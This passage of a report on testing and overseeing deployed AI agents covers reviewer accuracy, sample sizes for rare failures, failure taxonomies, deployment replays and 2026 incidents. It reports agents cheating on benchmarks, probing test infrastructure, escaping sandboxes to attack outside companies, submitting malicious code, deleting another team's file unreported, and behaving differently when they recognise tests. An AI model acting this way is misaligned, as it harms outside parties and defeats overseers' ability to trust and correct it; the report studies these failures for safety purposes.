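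The 39% is probably too low for cases that an agent has flagged as doubtful. In the experiment, passing checks suggested that the code was correct, and participants readily spotted faulty code when a check failed. Skill also seemed to matter, since the seven advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden defects and the six beginners fixed 17%. A clinician who audits the patient's record from scratch doesn't need to notice a flaw in the agent's reasoning, but the audit takes longer.

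A better interface may not make human oversight more reliable. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a new interface for checking the work of an agent that uses a computer. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but they weren't meaningfully more accurate. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that repeated requests for approval wear people down until they approve by reflex. A success rate from a trial with few approval requests may therefore not hold in a deployment with many.

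A company can measure how often its reviewers catch an agent's errors instead of assuming a rate. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* suggests occasionally planting wrong but harmless actions among the agent's proposals, recording how many the reviewers catch, and blocking any they miss. The measured rate also needs a margin for luck. If reviewers catch 45 of 50 planted errors, the true rate could plausibly be as low as 80%, so the cautious choice is to use 80%.

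READY also reports the lowest reviewer accuracy at which each policy would still qualify. That minimum is 67.7% for Sonnet 5 and 80.5% for GPT-5.4, so a hospital that doubted its reviewers' accuracy would have another reason to choose Sonnet 5.

### Are the test cases like the real ones?

The guarantee in step 5 covers only the population the cases represent. The clinical cases come from *CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which has 25 audit questions with 30 patients each, all from one large academic medical centre. Its makers balanced cases that would probably have a "yes", a "no" or an unclear answer, and warn that the mix doesn't reflect how common these answers are in practice. The READY paper nevertheless says the verdicts follow the "natural" distribution.

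The mix matters because the agents' "yes" verdicts were right 86% of the time and their "no" verdicts 66%. A hospital with a different mix should expect different accuracy, and probably a different amount of review.

The answer key is another weak point. Three AI systems judged each case with access to the full marking criteria, and the majority verdict became the reference answer. All three agreed on 556 of the 750 cases. Clinicians decided only the 11 cases with no majority, though a clinical board also reviewed a sample. Two of the three systems, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, were also among those tested. This could favour them, although Gemini 3.1 Pro did poorly.

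A random split into two halves protects against choosing a threshold that looks good only by chance. But both halves come from the same hospital and period, so the split can't show how well the threshold works when the cases change. A company could learn more by choosing the threshold on older cases and testing it on the latest month, or by holding back all the cases from one branch office for testing.

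Related cases also carry less information than their number suggests. *Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) uses a standard correction:

effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of cases, m is the average number in each related group and ρ is the correlation between results in the same group. The 375 held-out audits cover 25 questions, about 15 per question. With a correlation of 0.1, they would give about as much information as 156 independent cases. This correction applies if a hospital wants to use the agent for new audit questions. If it will only ask the same 25 questions in the same proportions, the effective number of cases is closer to 375.

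A company has no formula for checking whether its test cases cover the situations that matter. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) report in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* that there is no widely accepted standard for when a set of agent tests is sufficient. Developers rely on their own judgement about unusual cases and acceptable failure rates.

### How many cases does it take to rule out a rare failure?

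A few hundred cases are enough to check a target of 76%, but many companies need to know that a serious error is very rare. If an agent fails a share p of cases, the chance of no failures in n independent cases is (1 − p)^n. For p = 1%, this chance falls below 5% at 299 cases. A company therefore needs about 300 cases without a failure to show, at 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 1%.

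Zero failures in n cases rule out failure rates above roughly 3/n. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a plan for testing agents that operate computer networks, uses this rule to set the number of runs. Fifty runs without a failure still leave open a failure rate of almost 6%.

Each failure during the test raises the number of cases needed:

| To show a failure rate below | With no failures | With one failure | With two failures |
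|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | about 60 | about 95 | about 125 |
| 1% | about 300 | about 475 | about 630 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 | about 4,700 | about 6,300 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | about 47,000 | about 63,000 |

At a lower confidence of 90%, *CORE-RL* (2026) gives 45, 77 and 105 runs for a limit of 5% on a simulated control task.

A good agent can easily fail such a test. One that fails in 0.5% of cases is well within a limit of 1%, but it has only a 22% chance of completing 299 cases without a failure. The company should decide in advance whether it will extend the test after a failure, and calculate the number of cases required accordingly. Otherwise it may keep testing until the results look good by chance.

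A test can also end without a pass or a fail. *AgentAssay* (2026) gives an example with 50 runs and a required pass rate of 85%. The lower bound on the agent's pass rate is 78.9%, so the verdict is "inconclusive". This third option is sensible because a company that has to choose between pass and fail may treat a lack of evidence as a pass.

Repeating the same tasks is a poor way to reach these numbers. Suppose a company runs 30 tasks ten times each and sees no failures. If results on the same task have a correlation of 0.5, the correction for related cases makes the 300 runs equivalent to about 55 independent cases, which would rule out only failure rates above about 5%.

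Even a low failure rate can produce many failures over enough cases. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) studies the related problem of how many attempts a clean test record covers. It considers a dangerous task that an agent should be unable to complete, such as acquiring its own computing resources.

In one example, a task has four stages, and the agent fails all ten tries at each. The evaluator wants to show, at 97.5% confidence, that the agent has at most a 1% chance of completing the whole task. If every failure sends the agent back to the start, the test results support this claim for at least 169 attempts at individual stages. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, they support it for only ten. Both figures assume that the agent is no more capable in use than in the test. So a company can justify more use of the agent with the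 same test results if it limits the number of attempts and wipes the agent's progress after each failure.

Few companies can run 30,000 independent cases and check each result. For a rare but severe error, such as deleting a customer database, it is usually better to make the action impossible, for example by giving the agent a login that can't delete records. The company then has to verify only that the restriction works and that the agent can't delete records through any other tool it can reach.

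READY has an optional limit on severe losses, but small samples make it hard to check. One version limits the average loss in the worst 1% of cases, which would be about four of the 375 audits. Chatrath and colleagues say that when there are so few cases, evaluators should report "insufficient evidence" rather than relax the limit.

### A boundary borrowed from self-driving cars

Companies that develop self-driving vehicles can't test every situation on the road either, so they specify an operational design domain, the conditions in which a vehicle's automated system is designed to work. According to the standard definition, which *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) quotes, these conditions can include weather, geography, time of day and the type of road or traffic. A driverless taxi might be limited to mapped streets in one city and have to stop in heavy snow.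 Tests then have to cover those conditions, and good results don't show how well the vehicle drives outside them.

In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) proposed extending the idea to AI in general. Khlaaf argued that a general-purpose model has too many possible applications for anyone to assess its risk without defined conditions of use.

Several 2026 proposals apply the idea of an operating domain to agents. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) adds that the domain should reflect what is allowed as well as what is possible. For example, a robot may be able to cross a crowded hospital corridor even though hospital policy forbids it at certain hours. If the robot operates outside its domain, the safety guarantees no longer apply. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI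 Agents* (2026) proposes a certificate that ties the test evidence to one version of an agent.

The most detailed of these proposals is *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, a working draft from September 2026. It argues that specifying a domain is not enough for agents, because they can take a far wider range of actions than a car can. A claim of reliability therefore has four parts, each of which could turn out to be false. The table applies these parts to an invented agent that handles refunds.

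| Part of the claim | Example | What would disprove it |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | The agent acts alone up to $50, and a person approves larger refunds | The log shows that people approve every request within seconds |
| Operational design domain | Shop orders from the past 90 days, from US customers writing in English | The agent goes ahead with a warranty claim instead of handing it over |
| Actions | It may read orders and issue refunds, but not change bank details | Its login allows it to change bank details |
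| Controls | Refunds stop at $5,000 a day | The limit is in the policy document but not in the running software |

The draft also separates three levels of evidence: the company only describes what it believes it has deployed, the company tests the agent in its own systems, or an independent assessor runs the tests. Failing a critical safety requirement blocks approval, however high the agent's average success rate.

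This approach fits well with READY. The four parts define where the agent may work and what it may do, and READY estimates how reliable it is there with a given amount of review. Both are needed, because an agent can be inaccurate even in a well-defined domain, and a reliability figure means little if nobody knows which cases it covers.

A car's sensors can detect snow or darkness, but a refund agent has to recognise from a customer's message that a request is outside its domain, and it may not notice if it misunderstands the message. The draft therefore requires tests of whether the agent stops or asks for help when it receives such a request. Where possible, a company should also enforce the limits of the domain with ordinary software, for example by sending orders older than 90 days straight to a person.

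### When to test again

READY requires new runs after some changes but not others, and the draft on reliability profiles adds events that cancel an approval. Together they suggest the following rules:

| What changed | What to do |
|---|---|
| The target, the cost of review or the estimate of reviewer accuracy | Recalculate from the saved runs |
| The definition of success | Score the saved runs again if they contain enough information, otherwise run the agent again |
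| The model, scaffold, tools or access rights | Run the agent again |
| The types of cases or customers | Collect new cases and run the agent on them |
| An important control, such as a spending limit, is gone | Suspend the approval until the agent passes without it |
| The approval has reached its expiry date | Confirm that nothing relevant has changed, or test again |

An expiry date is useful because some changes happen without anyone at the company deciding on them. A supplier may update the model, or a team may add a tool to a shared platform that many agents use. Under the draft, a material change to a platform would cancel the approval of every agent that relies on it. That could mean a lot of retesting, so the draft also calls for platform owners to track which agents each change affects.

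Reviewers need retesting too. One person interviewed by Dissanayake and colleagues before their experiment described checking an AI's work closely at first, then stopping once it seemed to be doing well. A catch rate measured in the first month may therefore overstate the rate in the sixth, even if the agent hasn't changed. A large increase in the number of cases per reviewer is another reason to measure it again. Monitoring after release can reveal such changes between formal tests.

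READY also requires new held-out cases for the next test if a company changes its policy after seeing the results. The same caution should apply if the company changes its target and recalculates, since the new target may reflect what it learned from the first result. Testing many agents on the same cases creates a similar problem. If the true performance of 20 agents were just below the target, about one would still be expected to pass at 95% confidence by luck. A company that expects frequent model updates should therefore keep collecting and labelling new cases after the first approval, and include that work in the cost of running the agent.

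## Does measuring failures make deployment safer?

Repeated testing tells a company whether its agent still meets a target. To improve the agent, the company also needs to know how it fails. The argument for measuring failures systematically has five steps:

1. The company records everything the agent does, including in runs that appear to succeed.
2. People or software sort the failures into types.
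3. Someone traces each type to a cause.
4. The company removes the cause or blocks the harmful action.
5. The agent then does less harm in use.

Good evidence shows that recording failures reveals problems that a success rate doesn't show, and that people can largely agree on how to classify them. Tracing their causes is much harder. The tested fixes only partly work, and hardly anyone has measured whether harm falls once an agent is deployed.

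### What the logs of an airline agent contained

Log analysis is the systematic study of the full record of an agent's run, not just whether the agent passed. In May 2026, Kirgis and colleagues applied it to the airline section of τ-bench, where an agent must follow a written policy while serving a simulated customer. They studied runs by agents built on 13 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

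The researchers began with tasks that looked suspicious because agents passed them less than 5% of the time, or because stronger agents failed them more often than weaker ones. They used these tasks to develop rules for when to blame a failure on the benchmark. The agent had to have followed the policy and acted on a reasonable reading of what the customer wanted, and a fault in the task had to be the best explanation for the failing grade. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 applied the rules to the logs, and the researchers then checked the tasks by hand.

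Half of the 50 tasks were flawed. In nine, the answer key conflicted with the airline's policy. Another eight gave the simulated customer ambiguous instructions, and the remaining eight had errors in the database, tools or grading. For example, one tool for upgrading a passenger's cabin changed the price but not the cabin.

Removing the flawed tasks raised the agents' average pass^5 (five successes in five attempts) from 20.8% to 40.0%, which implies a pass^5 of less than 2% on the flawed tasks. The size of this increase is weak evidence by itself that the tasks were flawed, because the search started from tasks with very low success rates, and removing those would raise the average whether or not they were flawed. But a team at Amazon had checked the same 50 tasks separately, and the two teams agreed on 41 of them, so most of the errors are probably real.

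Among the AI judges, GPT-5 caught 23 of the 25 flawed tasks but wrongly flagged 12 sound ones, while Sonnet 4.5 caught 24 and wrongly flagged nine. A company that relied on such a judge alone would blame the test for some of its agent's real mistakes.

The logs also showed agents making a costly mistake: granting refunds, credits or upgrades that the policy forbids. In 13 of the 25 sound tasks, the simulated customer presses the agent for something forbidden, and an AI judge counted how often each agent gave in. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had about the same pass^5, but GPT-4 Turbo gave in roughly four times as often.

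Thirteen tasks are too few to predict how much an airline would lose, and the loss also depends on how many real customers push for exceptions. The result does suggest a remedy, such as requiring a person to approve exceptions, but Kirgis and colleagues corrected a benchmark and didn't test whether changing an agent made it give away fewer refunds.

### How well do people agree on types of failure?

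A failure taxonomy is a fixed list of the ways agents go wrong. One of the best known is MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, which covers teams of agents. According to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), it sorts 1,642 traces from seven frameworks into 14 types of failure. The types fall into three groups: faults in the system's design, such as an agent repeating steps; poor coordination, such as ignoring another agent's input; and poor checking, such as stopping before the task is done.

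Reading that many logs by hand is slow, so an AI model usually assigns the labels. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) reports that MAST's AI annotator matched expert labels with 94% accuracy and a kappa of 0.77. Kappa measures agreement after correcting for chance, and a score of 1 is perfect. It is more informative than accuracy if most runs show only a few of the 14 failure types.

*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) presents another failure taxonomy, for agents that debate an answer. It measures agreement between two annotators as the number of labels both chose divided by the number either chose. Human annotators scored 0.82 on broad failure types and 0.73 on detailed ones. That is enough agreement to find the most common failures, but not to show that a rare type has fallen from 3% of runs to 2%, because inconsistent labelling could easily produce a change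 of that size.

Counts like these can still help identify which problems to examine. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST to agents that carry out investigations and found a prevalence of 15.7% for repeated steps, compared with 0.8% for withheld information. In *Ask Your Advisor*, weaker models could consult stronger ones, and the labels showed that on coding tasks the weaker models often ignored advice they hadn't chosen to ask for.

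A company can't simply copy someone else's priorities, though, because common failures can differ by field. In the debate study, agents answering general questions tended to agree on a wrong answer, while those doing coding and finance tasks made more errors in reasoning and tool use. Huo and colleagues advise companies to have experts in their own field read a sample of logs before launch and list the recurring failures.

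### From a failure to its cause

A label such as "repeated steps" describes what went wrong but doesn't explain why. Huo and colleagues point out that in a run of 50 to 200 steps, a bad decision at step 7 may not become visible until step 50, after many decisions have built on it. They cite the Who&When benchmark, in which models must find the step that caused a failure, and describe the accuracy of even the leading models as "miserable". Newer methods help by checking each step against conditions that a correct run should meet, but their accuracy is still modest.

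AI judges also disagree with one another. *MAESTRO* (2026) gave three additional models a system's final response and the correct answer, and found that they could attribute the same failure to different causes. The judges did not see the system's logs, which may explain part of the disagreement.

Even a judge that finds the right step hasn't established whether the model, the instructions or a tool was at fault. To find out, someone has to change one of them and rerun the task. Kirgis and colleagues likewise warn against drawing causal conclusions from logs without an experiment. Agents are convenient to experiment on because testers can repeat the same situation many times, as Andon Labs did with its radio agent.

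### Fixes that worked in part

The clearest before-and-after figures come from a test reported in *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), in which 22 models attempted 23 cybersecurity exercises under three sets of instructions. The first set was ordinary, the second told the models to solve the exercise legitimately, and the third listed forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. An audit of all 1,518 runs found that 37.1% of passes under the ordinary instructions involved cheating, such as looking up a published solution.

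Under the strictest instructions, which were only a few lines long, the rate of cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. But eight models still passed some exercises by cheating, and four models cheated more under these instructions. Each model tried each exercise only once per set of instructions, so chance may explain some of those increases. The remaining cheating also shifted from web searches towards probing the test's infrastructure, so a company that counted only web searches would have overestimated how well the instructions worked.

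The study of debating agents similarly found that better evidence reduced failures, while restructuring the team mostly changed how the agents failed. A drop in one type of failure is therefore a weak sign of improvement unless the total also falls.

Catching a failure may not stop it from spreading. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with 20,111 agents that could see their teammates' submissions. When agents saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too. Even when an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% did. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were also more likely to cheat later on a new problem (70%, compared with 32% of agents that had seen an empty record). A company that runs teams of agents should therefore keep records of failures where its staff can study them but its other agents can't see them.

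There is little evidence on whether measuring failures makes deployed agents safer. The office shop that Anthropic ran with Andon Labs is one of the better examples. It largely stopped losing money after Anthropic changed the shop's procedures, but Anthropic also switched to newer models, so the improvement can't be credited to the procedures alone. A company could get a clearer answer by applying a fix to a random half of its cases for a month and comparing the harm in the two halves.

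### Forecasting failures by replaying real use

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tested a way for OpenAI to forecast a model's failures before customers encounter them. They took real ChatGPT conversations, removed identifying details and deleted the last reply. An unreleased model then wrote a new reply, and AI graders counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about the use of a tool. After the release, the same graders examined real conversations with the new model to check how accurate the forecast had been.

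OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. The forecasts were typically fairly close, with a median error of a factor of 1.5. For a behaviour that actually occurs ten times in 100,000 replies, a typical forecast would be 15 or about seven. When the rate of a behaviour changed by at least a factor of 1.5 from one model to the next, replays predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases, compared with seven for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts.

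For GPT-5.4, a much cruder forecast, which assumed that every rate would stay the same as with the previous model, was about as accurate overall as replays. Replays were more accurate on only 11 of the 20 behaviours. Among the 11 behaviours whose rates changed most, replays were more accurate on eight. Nobody knows beforehand which rates will change, but developers need warning of those changes, which a forecast of no change can never give.

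The largest forecasting error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute this more to differences between the replay software and the live product than to changes in what users asked. They estimate that with a faithful copy of the live product, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

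The GPT-5.4 results are also slightly weaker evidence than a true forecast would be. The researchers fixed their predictions before looking at the live results, but they had updated their method after the release.

Agents are harder to replay than chatbots because their actions change files and databases. Letting an untested model act on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. The researchers therefore used another model to simulate the tools when replaying about 120,000 runs by OpenAI employees' coding agents. The simulator had access to the original run, a copy of the code from that time, past tool responses and read-only versions of network services. When an AI judge had to pick the real run from a pair, it chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to chance. When the simulator lacked these resources, the judge chose the simulated run 11.6% of the time.

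OpenAI says replays have already informed its fixes and release decisions, but gives no figures for how much harm they prevented. Other companies could still copy the method on a smaller scale. Before changing its agent's model, a retailer could replay last month's customer requests with the new one, using tools that can't issue real refunds.

### The comparison with aviation

Researchers who favour incident reporting for agents often use aviation as their model. Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) proposes a system for agents similar to the US Aviation Safety Reporting System. It credits that system with "enormous safety gains" but offers no data to support the claim. Aircraft, training and air traffic control have also improved over the decades, so it would be hard to isolate the effect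 of the reports.

Aviation also relies on people who notice a mistake and are willing to report it, but AI agents can't be relied on to do this. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), reports cheating in all of its capability evaluations. The models did not reliably admit it when asked, according to a passage from the research quoted by CyberScoop. Reports of agents' mistakes therefore have to come from logs, users or the people affected.

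Agent failures are in some ways easier to learn from than aviation accidents. Investigators can replay a failed run but not a flight, and a developer can correct every copy of a model at once. But the lessons may become outdated sooner, because companies replace models far more often than airlines replace aircraft.

### What developers and testers disclosed in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity benchmark escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved message board while looking for ways to fool the benchmark's scorer. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI confirmed its part five days later.

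OpenAI then let two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research investigate at its offices for a total of six days. They published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Another case came out more slowly. In *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, Moody (2026) writes that OpenAI seems to have known for months before telling the public that its agents had taken over an old German-language wiki.

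By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour, most from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company's frontier training now runs without live internet access. This fix works even if OpenAI doesn't fully understand why an agent misbehaves, since an agent with no connection can't attack an outside company. But it applies only to training, and many customers need agents that can go online.

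Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had given the models internet access. Anthropic also blamed the models for discounting evidence that their surroundings were real. If both diagnoses are right, fixing the misconfiguration would prevent these break-ins but would not make the models less reckless.

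In AISI's own incident, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that the institute hadn't told the models to avoid the internet and was working on new network measures. AISI also replayed the scenario to see what would have prevented the attack. Its *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that telling the model its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the attack rate. Without the replay, testers might have added such a warning and assumed it worked.

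The disclosures of July and August didn't lead every tester to contain its agents. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes three similar incidents in October 2026 involving a company called Trajectory Labs. During an outside evaluation, agents probed Epoch AI's website and impersonated staff, though they reached no private data.

Nobody can tell from these cases whether incidents are becoming rarer, because developers and testers don't publish the number of runs alongside them. User reports have the same problem. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about agents, of which an AI classifier rated 41% negligible and 3.4% severe. The complaints are unverified, and an increase could just mean that more people use agents or post about them.

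### Gray Swan's cheating rates

Standard tests give every model the same scenarios, so the total against which failures are counted is known. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the public *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a measure of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The figures are averages over 25 scenarios.

| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
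| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Cheating here includes crossing a boundary to reach a goal. In one scenario Faisal describes, an agent had to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

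A buyer can use such figures to choose a different model without knowing why the first one cheats. The difference between 0.8% and 62.8% is far too large to be chance. Smaller differences are less certain, since the range for Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%, which almost reaches Neon's score. The ranking also changes with the hazard. Google's newest models were among the strongest against indirect prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads.

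Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that developers can't train on them. It pays for the public tests itself but also sells private tests to AI developers, which gives it a reason not to offend them. The tracker is days old, so it is too early to say whether the results have changed what anyone builds or buys.

### Models that recognise a test

Failure rates from tests are a weaker guide to real use if models behave better when they know they are being watched. Most tests are easy to recognise. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own work as real use or a test. It labelled as tests 99% to 100% of the records from standard tests, 5.4% of those from real conversations and 5.1% of those from replayed conversations. Replaying conversations therefore largely removes the clues that a model is being tested.

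A model that can recognise a test when asked may not behave differently because of it. In one group of alignment tests, GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 26.8% of runs, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. Anthropic chose the main case studies for its own audits from runs in which the model hadn't said it was being evaluated, but accepts that this precaution is far from sufficient.

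In the AISI replays, newer Claude models attacked less often than Mythos 5 but said more often that they were being tested. The attack rate alone therefore can't show whether the newer models are safer or just better at spotting a test. Testers could get closer to an answer by replaying real work in which both old and new models show few signs of recognising a test.

This problem can also make an agent look worse than it is. That may have happened with the Vending-Bench agent that considered withholding a simulated customer's refund. But the AISI result suggests that telling a model its victim is real doesn't always restrain it.

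### What a list of failures leaves out

Replays are unlikely to reveal very rare failures. OpenAI doesn't expect its method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. Testers can improve their odds of finding rare failures by sampling risky situations more heavily and correcting for this in the estimate. Kirgis and colleagues recommend that an automatic search for a failure such as a deleted database should prioritise not missing cases, since a person can quickly dismiss false alarms.

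Neither approach helps much if a new model can do things no earlier model could, because old conversations won't prompt it to do them. Blocking the most damaging actions, however, doesn't require having seen a model take them first.

Developers may also fix only what testers measure. Huo and colleagues cite a study of open-source agent projects in which just 7% to 8% of tests covered matters such as security, speed and privacy. Publishing a cheating rate could make this worse if developers train their models on similar scenarios and neglect other hazards. Keeping test items private makes such training harder, and reporting many hazards side by side makes neglect easier to see. For further protection, a company can have someone regularly read randomly chosen logs without a list of failures to look for.

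A list of failures can also create false confidence, because people may assume it is complete. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studied agents that work for different people and hold private information. Some of the failures it found have no counterpart in MAST. For example, whether one agent discovers what another can do can depend on how someone worded a request. In the collection of user complaints, 43% of reports are labeled "other misalignment", which means that much of what went wrong didn't fit a more specific category.

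The way people collect incidents can be just as misleading. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* states that routine monitoring could have caught every case it describes, since none of the agents effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence. That is encouraging, but an incident that left no evidence would be unlikely to appear in such a collection. Errors that a company plants to test its reviewers can also help it estimate how much its monitoring misses. If reviewers find 40 of 50 planted errors in the logs, the company's list probably omits about a fifth of real failures, and more if real failures are harder to spot than planted ones.
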